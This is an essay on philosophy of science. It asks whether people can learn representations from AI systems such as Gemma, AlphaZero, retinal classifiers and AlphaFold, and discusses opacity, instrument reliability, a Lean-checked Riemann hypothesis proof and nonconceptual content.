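After learning a word for single-sentence answers, Gemma listed "lack" among its synonyms. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65 percent of the way to a single sentence. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, the median length fell from 37 sentences to 4. They call such words machine-only synonyms because they affect models in a way that people would not expect.

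In the blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt adds that an ordinary request for a single-sentence answer does not produce the same terse tone. The researchers thought they had taught the model about sentence count, but "lack" seems to capture something they had put into the examples without noticing. This illustrates how a familiar label can mislead, but it is weak evidence that the model has a concept foreign to humans, since anyone can grasp the idea of a terse answer once someone points it out.

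The larger limitation is that people chose all seven properties. When the model describes one of them, it is translating a concept that people supplied back to them, and a concept that no human chose might be much harder to describe. The experiments come closest to testing such a concept with a word trained on answers to which a stronger model assigns higher probability. People can define that property, but they can't tell whether an answer has it by reading the answer. The researchers could steer the model towards more probable answers, both alone and in combination with shorter and more numerical ones, but this didn't show them what makes an answer probable.

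Hewitt also acknowledges that nobody knows when models can describe what they have learned, and wonders whether they describe it less well when a task depends less on particular words. Sometimes the descriptions themselves need explaining. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) reports that models occasionally make up words when asked to explain a coined one.

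### Learning from AlphaZero

Chess players usually learn a new idea by solving puzzles that use it, often before they can put it into words. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, is a promising source of new ideas because it learned chess entirely by playing against itself and plays better than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) still found many strong correspondences between the program's internal representations and human chess concepts.

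Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for the part of AlphaZero's representations that is unfamiliar to humans. AlphaZero combines a network with a search through possible continuations, so for any position the researchers could compare the line of play it chose with lines it rejected. They looked for a direction in the network's activations along which the chosen line scored higher at every step. If two units had activations of 3 and 5 on the chosen line and 1 and 5 on the rejected one, a direction that used only the first unit would tell the lines apart. Among the directions that worked, the researchers favored those that used few units.

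To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, the researchers used positions where two strong versions of it disagreed about the best move. They also compared AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games by running more than 17,000 positions from each through the network. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and those from human games spanned 7,857. In the network's input, the counts were nearly equal, at 728 for AlphaZero's games and 730 for human games. This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games lack, but the counts don't show what it is.

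The search produced far more candidates than anyone could teach, so the researchers filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20 percent of the concept's example positions. The researchers trained this student on some of the examples and tested it on others. In successful cases, 50 passes through a small set of examples taught the student as much about such positions as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training would have. It also learned much more from these examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

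The second filter kept a concept only if the main directions in AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than the main directions in human games could. This filter removed 27.1 percent of the concepts that had passed the first, so fewer than 18 candidates in 1,000 would pass both.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world title holders, then tried to learn 13 of the surviving concepts. Each first attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

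| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 out of 52 (25 percent) to 24 out of 51 (47 percent). Performance improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error seems too small. If the changes are whole numbers, then eight gains, three zeros and two losses that add up to 11 have a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement could still be statistically significant, but less clearly so.

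It is also uncertain what the grandmasters learned. Seeing several of AlphaZero's solutions may have just encouraged them to look for stranger moves, though Schut and colleagues think this is less likely with players who routinely search for unobvious ideas. A control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles could have shown whether this happened. The study used a control of this kind only for the student network.

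One of the concepts shows how hard these patterns are to describe. In the first example, the natural move is to develop White's bishop to e3. AlphaZero instead attacks with the bishop on g5, provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats to e3. The detour is useful, though it seems to waste time, because the pawn move weakens Black's king enough for White to give up a queen for a bishop and a knight later. Without the pawn on h6, White would be losing. In the second example, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice many moves later.

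Each plan makes sense once someone explains it, but Schut and colleagues admit that exactly what the plans have in common is not obvious. They describe the concept roughly as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for strategic ends, which would cover a great deal of good chess. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four, so the player may have learned to use a pattern that neither the player nor the researchers could define.

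Humans may have more to learn from other chess programs. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers but only 50 to 65 percent in deeper ones. They interpret this as a drift towards alien representations. Accuracy could also fall because layers close to the final choice of move have discarded information about the centre that they no longer need.

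### Who gets taught, and what

If the players' improvement was real, the chess experiment shows that people can learn some unfamiliar concepts, but it doesn't show how many. Schut and colleagues taught only the small minority of candidate concepts that had passed their filters, and they deliberately chose some of the best players alive as students, where an average club player might have learned nothing. They refer to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that learners can, with guidance, master things just beyond their current ability, and they expected only top players to be able to learn AlphaZero's concepts.

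The filter's results do not show that 97.6 percent of AlphaZero's concepts are beyond human understanding. Many of the candidates were probably ideas people already knew or patterns peculiar to a single position. The filter also tested whether a concept could be taught to another version of AlphaZero. That version has the same kind of network as its teacher, so it might easily learn concepts that a person could not. A person might also learn from an explanation what the network could not learn from 50 passes through a few examples.

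The five concepts on which the grandmasters failed to improve are more relevant, since these had passed every filter. People may be unable to learn them, but with only four puzzles before and about four after, an unlucky draw of hard puzzles is just as plausible. The players also had limited time and could not ask AlphaZero why it had rejected their own moves. And the method looked only for concepts that correspond to a single direction using few units, so the players were never shown anything that AlphaZero stores in a more complicated form.

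### Teaching the retinal cues

Telling a man's retina from a woman's should be a simpler test, because people already know the category and lack only the cues. In a 2023 study, Delavari and colleagues tried to teach ophthalmologists to do it. They studied pictures of what a trained network responded to, formed hypotheses about how men's and women's eyes differ, tested them on other photographs, and taught the cues that held up. The ophthalmologists started at chance and improved with training.

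That result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn from machines. The method also avoids the noise that researchers would teach if they included every plausible difference they saw in pictures of what a network responds to. But people had to recognize a cue and put it into words before it could become a hypothesis, so the method would miss anything in the pictures that nobody could describe.

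There may also be a limit to how well named cues can predict. Yamashita and colleagues used a computer to measure and weigh their cues, which still predicted sex much less well than the best network did. A doctor who judged the same cues by eye would presumably do worse. The doctor would have learned something true about retinas, but not the network's way of telling them apart.

What people learn may not carry over to other patients either. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* reports strong results from a small training set of photographs of eyes with diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina. It suggests that diseased eyes may differ between the sexes in ways that healthy eyes do not. If so, a doctor trained on healthy eyes would have to learn some new cues for these patients.

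### Different standards of learning

Whether any of these people acquired the machine's representation depends on what counts as learning from it. In a 2022 paper on scientific understanding with artificial intelligence, Krenn and colleagues distinguish three roles a machine can play. It can work like a microscope and reveal what scientists could not otherwise observe, inspire them with surprising results that they then make sense of, or gain new understanding itself and pass it on.

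The retinal study fits the second role, since the network supplied hints and people interpreted them. The chess experiment mostly fits it too, because AlphaZero provided good moves but the grandmasters had to work out the reasons themselves. Gemma's descriptions of coined words look more like the third role, but since people had supplied the concepts, the model passed on nothing new to science.

Barman and colleagues proposed in 2024 that researchers measure a person's or machine's understanding of a subject by testing whether they can recall facts about it, explain them, and work out what would happen if conditions were different. The account of modular addition does well by this standard, because Nanda and colleagues could predict what deleting a frequency would do to the network. The chess scores are weaker evidence, because a grandmaster who finds AlphaZero's move in a new position may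 have understood the plan, or may just have a feeling for the kind of move AlphaZero tends to play. Some players' comments do suggest understanding. One explained that the quiet queen move stops an enemy knight and protects a pawn. The researchers could have tested this properly by moving one pawn and asking whether the plan still worked.

### When translation needs the missing theory

The philosopher Kieval's *Automated Discoveries, Understanding, and Semantic Opacity* describes a situation in which all of these methods could fail. There, scientists need a theory to translate a model's output, but that theory is what they hoped to get from the output. Kieval calls this vicious circle, mentioned earlier, semantic opacity. (Facchini and Termine's *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems* uses the same term for one of three types of opacity in a separate classification.) Kieval is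 concerned with unsupervised models, which look for structure in data without labelled answers.

Suppose a program sorts recordings of whale calls into nine groups, and biologists want to know what the groups mean. They ran the program because they have no theory of whale communication that would let them check whether group 4 contains calls to young or warnings about predators. Standard tools for explaining AI models might show which frequencies in a recording put it in group 4. That would explain how the program sorts the calls, but not what the whales are doing. This seems to be why Kieval considers such tools poorly suited to the problem.

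None of the successes above had to overcome this difficulty, because people could check their understanding of the machine against something they did not have to get from the machine. Nanda and colleagues knew what addition was before they examined the network. The rules of chess determine who has won, so a player can test a strange plan of AlphaZero's by playing it out. The researchers who coined words could count sentences, and those who studied retinas knew which patients were men.

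The circularity may be less strict than it looks, though. People built thermometers and compared them with one another long before they had a good theory of heat, and used the readings to improve both the theory and the instruments. Similarly, the biologists might notice that whales dive after calls from group 4, play back some of these calls, and see what the whales do. This would require some assumptions, such as that diving is a response to the call, but not a finished theory of whale communication.

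In *Strong Novelty Regained*, Champion responds to arguments that a machine learning system's results can be new only to a limited degree because scientists need background theory to design and interpret the system. Champion replies that these arguments treat too many assumptions as disqualifying. If so, scientists can use some theory to interpret a model's output and still revise that theory in response to the output. Semantic opacity would then be a serious obstacle mainly where scientists can't intervene or measure independently, as might happen with a model of the early universe.

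Semantic opacity also makes the selection problem worse. Machine concepts that depend on a missing theory would expand human representations the most, but they are also the ones researchers are least likely to recognize, name or choose for a lesson. A list of concepts that people have learned will therefore make the first response look more effective than it is. To find out how far it can go, researchers would have to take a random sample of the machine concepts shown to affect a model's performance, try to teach all the concepts in the sample, and publish the failures.

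## Second response: accept limits and rely on tested instruments

The second response to Humphreys's problem is to accept that people may never grasp some representations, and to look for other grounds for trusting the results. A random sample of machine concepts would probably include some that nobody managed to learn, but scientists could still use the machine, much as doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

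### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the best-known argument for a permanent limit in a 1989 paper about the mind–body problem. He calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that property. Rats are presumably closed to some things that monkeys can grasp, and monkeys to many things that people can. Human minds evolved too, so it would be surprising if they were not closed to some things. McGinn adds that closure is no reason to doubt that a property exists.

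His own example is the property of the brain that explains consciousness. People learn about their experiences through introspection and about brains through observation, but neither method shows them both. He thinks inference doesn't help either, because reasoning from observations of the brain leads only to more physical properties.

McGinn goes through the ways people form concepts and tries to show that none of them can reach the property, so he does not argue only from the failure of earlier attempts. A similar argument about neural networks would have to rule out every way of finding out what an activation stands for, including changing the activation and watching the output, displaying the data in a new form, studying examples, and building another instrument to help. I know of no argument that does this, and McGinn was not trying to give one.

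Daniel Dennett objected to the comparison with monkeys. A monkey is not puzzled by electrons, because it cannot understand questions about them, whereas people can ask how the brain produces consciousness. They can also ask what the images that activate some unit have in common. This makes our position less like the monkey's, although being able to ask a question doesn't guarantee an answer.

Humphreys's essential epistemic opacity is also relative to a kind of knower, but it concerns processes. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* criticizes one of the reasons Humphreys gives for it, that computers work too fast for people to follow. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, but people can examine it afterwards.

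### Why failure so far proves little

In 1835 Auguste Comte wrote that people would never learn the chemical composition of the stars. About twenty-five years later, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen identified elements in the Sun from dark lines in its light. Comte had treated the methods of his day as the only possible ones. Anyone who infers a permanent limit from current research on neural networks risks the same mistake.

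A stronger argument comes from counting. Forty squares on a Game of Life board, each live or dead, can form 2⁴⁰ different patterns, or about 1.1 trillion. A rule that sorts these patterns into two groups must give a yes or a no for each one, so there are 2 to the power of 1.1 trillion possible rules. Texts of up to a trillion bits can describe only about 2 to the power of 1 trillion of them, so almost every rule needs a longer text. At eight bits per character, six characters per word and 250 words per minute, a person would need almost 160 years without a break to read a trillion bits.

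So some patterns have no full description short enough for a person to read. But this doesn't show that any machine has learned such a pattern, because a network's weights, given its layout, already fully describe the rule it follows. At 32 bits per weight, a person could read all 22 million weights of one of Poplin's retinal networks in about a thousand hours, but probably still wouldn't understand the rule. For a network of that size, the difficulty is in understanding the rule, and we can't tell from the number of bits how far people's understanding can improve.

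Whether some machine representations will remain beyond human understanding is therefore an open question. Scientists who use the machines today need a reason to trust them that doesn't depend on the answer.

### The overlap argument

Someone who doubts a telescope can point it at a distant tower, read the inscription, and then walk over to check. If the telescope is right whenever people can check it, they have some reason to trust it about the moons of Jupiter. In *Extending Ourselves*, Humphreys calls this the overlap argument. If an instrument's results match what people can observe for themselves, that gives them reason to trust it beyond the range of human abilities. People can then use the tested instrument to check the next one.

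Relying on an instrument outside the range where it can be checked against others assumes that it works the same way there. A mercury thermometer may agree with every other thermometer all summer, but mercury freezes at about −39 °C, and below that temperature the reading is worthless. Anyone who knows how the thermometer works can predict this failure, but the summer readings alone give no sign of it.

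For this reason Humphreys did not think a good record was enough. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, a paper about AlphaFold, reports his view that an instrument's reliability ultimately comes from the theoretical knowledge its builders put into it. A user who knows none of the theory can still rely on the instrument, because the builders knew it.

A user can calculate how much confidence an instrument's test record justifies. If the error rate is 1 percent, the chance that the instrument gets 300 cases in a row right is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. So after 300 tests without an error, a user can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1 percent. But this holds only if new cases come from the same source as the tests. Korot's retinal classifier, for example, did worse on photographs from a different source.

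People know the limits within which a thermometer is reliable, but they often don't know them for a trained network, because nobody knows which properties of the input it depends on. The network will usually produce an output for any image of the right size, including images unlike anything in its training data.

But elsewhere in the same book, Humphreys writes that where opacity is unavoidable, "we must abandon the insistence on epistemic transparency for computational science" (quoted in Creel) and improve models by trial and error instead. I think the two passages are compatible. He was writing about simulations, whose results scientists can usually compare with a theory even if they cannot follow the calculation. The advice is riskier for a trained network in a field without such a theory.

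### Reliability without a theory

In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed this kind of trust into a general account called computational reliabilism. It holds that a person is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning one that mostly produces true beliefs, even if nobody has inspected every step. Evidence of reliability can come from checking that the program solves its equations correctly, comparing its results with measurements, testing whether the results hold when the model is changed slightly, and asking experts.

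*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* argues that this does not work for AlphaFold's most valuable results. By 2020 the main public database held about 170,000 protein structures, most of them from laboratory experiments. By 2024 AlphaFold had predicted more than 200 million, over a thousand times as many as the 2020 database held. For most of these predictions, biologists have no measurement to compare them with and no general theory of folding from which to derive them.

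The paper presents three claims that cannot all be true:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from theories, laws or mechanisms that are themselves scientific knowledge.
3. Scientific knowledge cannot be completely inaccessible to every human being.

It rejects the third. Following the philosopher Alexander Bird, it holds that science as a whole can have knowledge because of the role the knowledge plays, whether or not any individual has it. A principle of protein folding that AlphaFold had learned could then be scientific knowledge even if no human could ever access it.

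That is a large concession, and it is not clear that anyone has to make it. The paper defends the second claim partly by comparing AlphaFold to a lottery. A ticket holder knows that the odds against winning are a million to one, but doesn't know that this particular ticket will lose. Perhaps a biologist likewise doesn't strictly *know* the shape of an untested protein. But a biologist choosing which molecules to try in the laboratory can manage with a good estimate of how often AlphaFold is wrong. Biologists can get that estimate by testing AlphaFold on structures that laboratories determined after its training. Those tests are a better guide for proteins that resemble the tested ones than for those that don't, so the problem of the domain remains.

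Anyone who rejects the third claim also assumes that AlphaFold contains a principle of folding. If Duede is right that the burden of proof lies with those who think a network's inner parts represent something, AlphaFold's success alone is not enough to show that it contains such a principle.

### Hints and findings

Duede has proposed that scientists treat an opaque model's output as a hint about where to look. They can then justify whatever they find by other means. This avoids much of the difficulty, because treating the output as a finding would require them to justify it, which the model's opacity makes hard.

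One of Duede's examples is about knots, which in mathematics are closed loops in space. Some of a knot's measurements, such as a whole number called the signature, σ, come from algebra. Others, such as a volume, come from the geometry of the space around the knot. Mathematicians thought the two kinds might be connected but did not know how. In 2021 Davies and colleagues, a team of mathematicians and DeepMind researchers, trained a network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric measurements. It was right about 78 percent of the time, which suggested that the two kinds were connected.

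They then looked at which inputs affected the network's predictions most, and three stood out. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the slope, and guessed a formula. They found knots that broke it, revised it, and proved that for some constant c, every knot K of the type they studied satisfies

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

Here vol is the volume and inj measures how narrow the space around the knot gets. The proof doesn't rely on the network, so it would be valid even if the network's 78 percent accuracy had been a fluke.

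Biologists often use AlphaFold less cautiously. According to *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, most take its structures at face value. In drug research, later laboratory tests check the candidate drug, not the protein's structure. A drug can fail for many reasons, so its failure is weak evidence of whether AlphaFold got the protein right. Duede's distinction is sound, but it helps only scientists who go on to check the model's output.

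### The missing link to the world

Justifying a result is different from understanding it. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that a lack of evidence connecting a model to a phenomenon does more than the model's opacity to stop scientists from understanding the phenomenon through the model. Sullivan calls this lack of evidence link uncertainty.

The argument starts with a model that Thomas Schelling published in 1971. Two kinds of coin sit on a board with some empty squares. If more than 70 percent of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest empty square. A coin with eight neighbours therefore stays if five of them are of the other kind and moves if six are. After enough moves the board is segregated, even though the rule allows a coin to stay where most of its neighbours are of the other kind.

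Anybody can follow these rules, and for many purposes it makes no difference whether a person or a computer moves the coins, or which language the program is written in. But the model alone shows only that mild preferences *could* produce segregated neighbourhoods. To learn whether they do, researchers had to study how people choose where to live, and when they did this years later, they found limited support for the idea. If institutional racism had turned out to cause all segregation, the model would have been just as transparent but would not have explained segregation in any actual city.

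This shows that transparency isn't enough for understanding. It is less convincing as evidence that opacity does little harm. The researchers knew what to look for because they knew the coins moved according to preferences. If nobody can say what a network responds to, it is much harder to collect evidence that the same factor operates in the world. Sullivan is right that the link is what matters in the end, but representational opacity is one reason the link is hard to establish.

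Creel is less willing to accept an opaque system. Detectors at the Large Hadron Collider register about 600 million particle collisions a second, and software discards all but 100 or so. Some physicists called the prospect of letting a neural network choose which to keep "a nightmare", because they could not reconstruct why it had kept one collision and discarded another. The discarded data are lost, so an error in the sorting could erase the evidence of that error.

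Creel separates three things that people may know about a program: which algorithm it carries out, how the code carries it out, and what happened when it ran on a particular machine with particular data. People can sometimes know one of these without the others. For example, a physicist who can't say what rule a network has learned may still be able to find out that a faulty sensor gave it bad data. People who accept limits on their understanding therefore don't have to treat the whole system as a black box, and they may find the fault in a part they can examine.

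### Understanding as skill

A radiologist may spot a tumour in an X-ray without being able to say how they recognised it. Stuart argues in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding, Applied to the Case of AI-Assisted Science* that this can also be a form of understanding. Someone has pragmatic understanding of something if they have, and are responsible for having, skills that help them achieve their aims with it.

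Other philosophers have identified this sort of understanding with abilities, which Stuart thinks is too broad. Sharp eyesight is an ability that lets a person see more detail in the X-ray without understanding it any better. A skill is specific to a task, and people can learn it and have some control over when they use it. The radiologist also deserves credit for acquiring it. Stuart cites a four-year study of ecologists which found that scientists often develop the relevant skills before anyone has spelled out the method.

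By this standard an AI program has no pragmatic understanding, but people can use one to increase their own. The chess grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions may be an example.

Stuart's account also suggests what a responsible user of an opaque instrument might know. A skill is better developed if it holds up when circumstances change. A biologist who copies structures out of AlphaFold's database has access to a lot of information, but Stuart would compare this to standing in an archive without understanding history. A biologist who has learned which kinds of protein AlphaFold tends to get wrong has a skill that helps with the problem the overlap argument leaves open. That biologist might still not know why proteins fold as they do, and anyone who thinks science should explain this will want more than Stuart's kind of understanding.

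### Explaining, classifying and keeping control

How much opacity matters depends on what the scientists are trying to do. Ratti makes this point against Humphreys with a case from cancer genomics. Molecular biologists traditionally want a mechanism, an account of which genes and proteins interact to produce a tumour. To get one from a trained model, they would have to match the model's parts to biological entities, and the relations between those parts to biological activities. López-Rubio and Ratti argued in 2021 that this is impossible in practice, because models predict better as they use more features, and nobody can grasp a mechanism with too many parts.

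Biologists also want to sort tumours into molecular types. They don't need to interpret the model's parts to do this, because they can compare its classes with clinical and laboratory measurements. Ratti concludes that opacity takes away scientists' control only for a narrow set of goals, mainly explanation.

I think this is mostly right, but the comparison with laboratory measurements is the overlap argument again. Suppose the model splits a known type of tumour in two. If existing measurements show the same split, biologists have learned little from the model that they couldn't have found without it. If they don't, those measurements can't support the new classes, and biologists need fresh evidence, such as a difference in survival time between patients in the two groups.

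Ratti's other criticism is that Humphreys looks too narrowly at what happens inside the network. People choose the problem, collect the data and decide what counts as good performance, and these decisions are harder than they look. One common score for a tumour detector combines its precision P, the share of its alarms that are real tumours, with its recall R, the share of real tumours that set off an alarm:

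F = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

The number β sets how much more recall matters than precision, and a person has to choose it because computing can't settle which errors matter more. If detector A has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6, and detector B has the reverse, both score 0.72 when β is 1. When β is 2, A scores 0.64 and B scores 0.82. A hospital that worries most about missed tumours would therefore pick B.

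Such choices keep people involved, but people still don't know what the winning detector's internal states stand for, which was Humphreys's complaint. Ratti also concedes that the tools influence the scientists who use them. If the tools are good at classifying and bad at explaining, biologists who adopt them will drift towards questions about classification. A field that used to value mechanisms may come to value predictions instead, and scientists could accept a limit in this way without deciding to.

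### A proof too long to read

The Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859, shows what reliance without understanding looks like when the representation itself is not foreign. It concerns the zeta function, which starts out as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, ζ(s) is zero only where the real part of s is exactly ½. The positions of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread.

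On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) The communities had confirmed that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves that exact statement, and that several independently written checkers accept the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of these checkers took less than half an hour.

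The checkers tested the result itself, so nobody had to trust Claude's record. The overlap argument, by contrast, uses an instrument's earlier results to support its next one. The proof also contains nothing like an uninterpreted activation, because every term in it has a definition that leads back, step by step, to Lean's basic rules, and someone who knows Lean can read any given line.

They could not read all 17 million lines, which would take about 16 years at ten seconds a line and eight hours a day. Alpöge released no written version because such versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Only one of the roughly 175,000 files contained comments, according to Jay (2026) in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Volunteers tried to shorten the proof by deleting everything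 the final theorems didn't use, but they could remove only about 8 percent, and what was left would not compile.

On 25 November, five days after the original, a team at Anthropic released a version of about 76,000 lines, which Luke Sernau and colleagues had written with Claude's help. At the same ten seconds a line, a person could read it in under a month. The team also released a version of about 300,000 lines with explanations for human readers. The original's 17 million lines therefore did not prove that the argument was too big for people.

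Mathematicians so far understand the proof unevenly, since reading every line does not guarantee understanding it. The strategy is fairly clear to them, and the online guide *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lays it out. If the zeta function had a zero with real part 0.6, certain weighted sums over the primes up to x would have to swing by amounts that grow roughly like x⁰·⁶. The proof shows that suitable combinations of such sums stay below a ceiling slightly above x⁰·⁵ throughout very long ranges, each from some Y to Y¹·⁵ (for example, from 10,000 to a million). For large enough x, the required swings would exceed this ceiling, so no such zero exists. The same reasoning rules out every real part above ½, and a known symmetry of the zeta function then rules out those below it.

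The hard part is the ceiling, which comes from long chains of constructions in modern number theory. People have not yet written a complete account of it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page draft guide written with the help of three AI systems, reduces the ceiling to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms but proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation but also leaves the key arithmetic bound underived. The Lean proof does not have these gaps.

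In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked the result the least "digested" of three announced that day and expected digestion to take some time. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought distilling the ideas would take years. Neither Tao nor Aaronson suggested that digesting the result was impossible.

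Some philosophers would say that the problem is not solved until this work is done. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logical notion of proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which shows people why a theorem is true and gives them ideas to use elsewhere. Writing in September about a different AI result, on the equations of fluid flow, they held that a real solution must meet both standards. They are right that a proof can meet either standard without meeting the other, whether or not one accepts their use of "solution". On the day Alpöge released the Lean proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. An expert had been reading Masullo's proof for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

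A hospital cannot get this kind of certainty about a tumour detector. Lean can check a proof because mathematicians have already stated the theorem exactly and a proof either follows the rules or doesn't. Nobody can define malignancy in terms of pixels, so no program can check the detector's answer this way, and the hospital has to wait for a biopsy to learn whether the detector was right.

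## Third response: content without concepts

A hospital waiting for a biopsy can still make some use of the detector's answer, even though nobody knows what the detector's internal states stand for. The third response to Humphreys's problem is to accept that such states can convey something about the world without concepts. The idea comes from the philosophy of perception, where philosophers have debated for decades whether human sight works this way.

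The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) gives the central claim that some mental states can represent the world even if whoever is in them lacks the concepts needed to specify what they represent. Beliefs are usually thought to require those concepts. A woman who believes that her car is in the driveway must have the concepts of a car and a driveway, and it would be wrong to describe her belief in terms of particles, even though the car consists of particles.

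### More shades than concepts

Gareth Evans introduced the notion of content without concepts in 1982, when he questioned whether people have as many colour concepts as there are shades they can tell apart. Suppose a woman looks at two paint chips, red 27 and red 29. She sees that they differ, but unless she is an expert on colours, she has no concept of either shade and judges only that both are red. Her experience is therefore more specific than any judgement she can make about it.

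Christopher Peacocke worked out what the content of such an experience might be. His account covers every point that the viewer can distinguish, located relative to her body, and specifies whether there is a surface there and, if so, its orientation, solidity, hue, brightness and saturation. The content is the set of all the ways of filling the space around her that fit these values, and her experience is correct if the space is actually filled in one of those ways. She can have the experience without having the concepts used in this description.

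The description leaves something out, because a square standing on one corner can look like a tilted square or an upright diamond while the values at every point stay the same. Peacocke traced the difference to whether the viewer sees the symmetry about lines through the middles of the sides or the symmetry about lines through the corners. A viewer can see either symmetry without having a concept of symmetry.

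There are other reasons to separate seeing from judging. People see how far away a door is without seeing the distance in inches or centimetres. *Nonconceptual Content and the Nature of Perceptual Experience* adds that an illusion can persist after the viewer knows it is an illusion, so experience does not simply follow belief.

John McDowell replied that the woman does have a concept of red 27, which she can express by looking at the chip and thinking "that shade". Critics objected that she can't use this supposed concept again. If someone takes the chip away and shows her red 28 a minute later, she may be unable to say whether it is the same shade, because people remember shades less precisely than they see them. Sean Kelly formalized this objection as the re-identification condition, which requires someone who has a concept to be able to recognize another instance of it later. Some defenders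 of McDowell loosen the condition or reject it. Other critics have objected that she must see the shade before she can pick it out in thought, so picking it out can't give her experience its content.

Even if McDowell is right that people can form a concept of any shade they see, he still has to show that they could not see the shade without that concept. This allows a middle position, which is useful for thinking about machines. A person or machine might need no concepts to be in a certain state, and people might still be able to form concepts of everything that state conveys.

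### States and contents

*Nonconceptual Content and the "Space of Reasons"* (Heck 2000) distinguishes two meanings of "non-conceptual content". On what Heck calls the state view, someone can be in a perceptual state without having the concepts that specify its content, but that content may be of the same kind as a belief's. The stronger content view holds that beliefs and perceptions have different kinds of content, usually because beliefs consist of concepts and perceptions do not.

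Heck's later paper *Are There Different Kinds of Content?* points out that the argument from shades supports only the state view. *Yes, We Can*, a blog post about how to get from one view to the other, makes the same point about arguments from the perception of animals and infants. José Luis Bermúdez doubts that one view can be true without the other. If beliefs and perceptions had the same kind of content, it would be hard to explain why only beliefs require concepts.

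It isn't obvious what it means for a content to consist of concepts. Heck approaches this by asking what contents are for. Treating beliefs as structured helps explain patterns in what people think, such as why a person who believes two things also tends to believe them both together. Labelling every belief with a different ordinal number (first, second, third and so on) would tell the beliefs apart but wouldn't help explain these patterns. The best known pattern is Evans's generality constraint, which says roughly that anyone who can think "Ann is tall" and "Bob is rich" can also think "Ann is rich" and "Bob is tall".

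If a network's states for individual things and for properties recombine freely, they behave like concepts in at least this respect. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes an experiment by Feng and colleagues, who trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's activations, on a language model. One probe detected names, another detected countries, and a third matched each name to its country. Together they could recover a statement such as "Greg lives in Italy". The model seems to link a name and a country by giving them matching values in one part of its activations. The test covered a small artificial world, but it suggests we should not assume that everything inside a network is non-conceptual.

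### Detectors, evidence and testimony

Humphreys applied the idea to instruments in *Network Epistemology*. He held that a detector can isolate a property much as sight isolates green. A toddler can sort green blocks from red ones before learning any colour concepts, and a light sensor behind a green filter can do something similar without a mind.

Turning an image into numbers does not add concepts either. A digital camera typically records red, green and blue at each point on a scale from 0 to 255, which allows about 16.8 million (256³) colours. These numbers are more precise than any vocabulary of colour words, but the camera has no concept of green or of a face.

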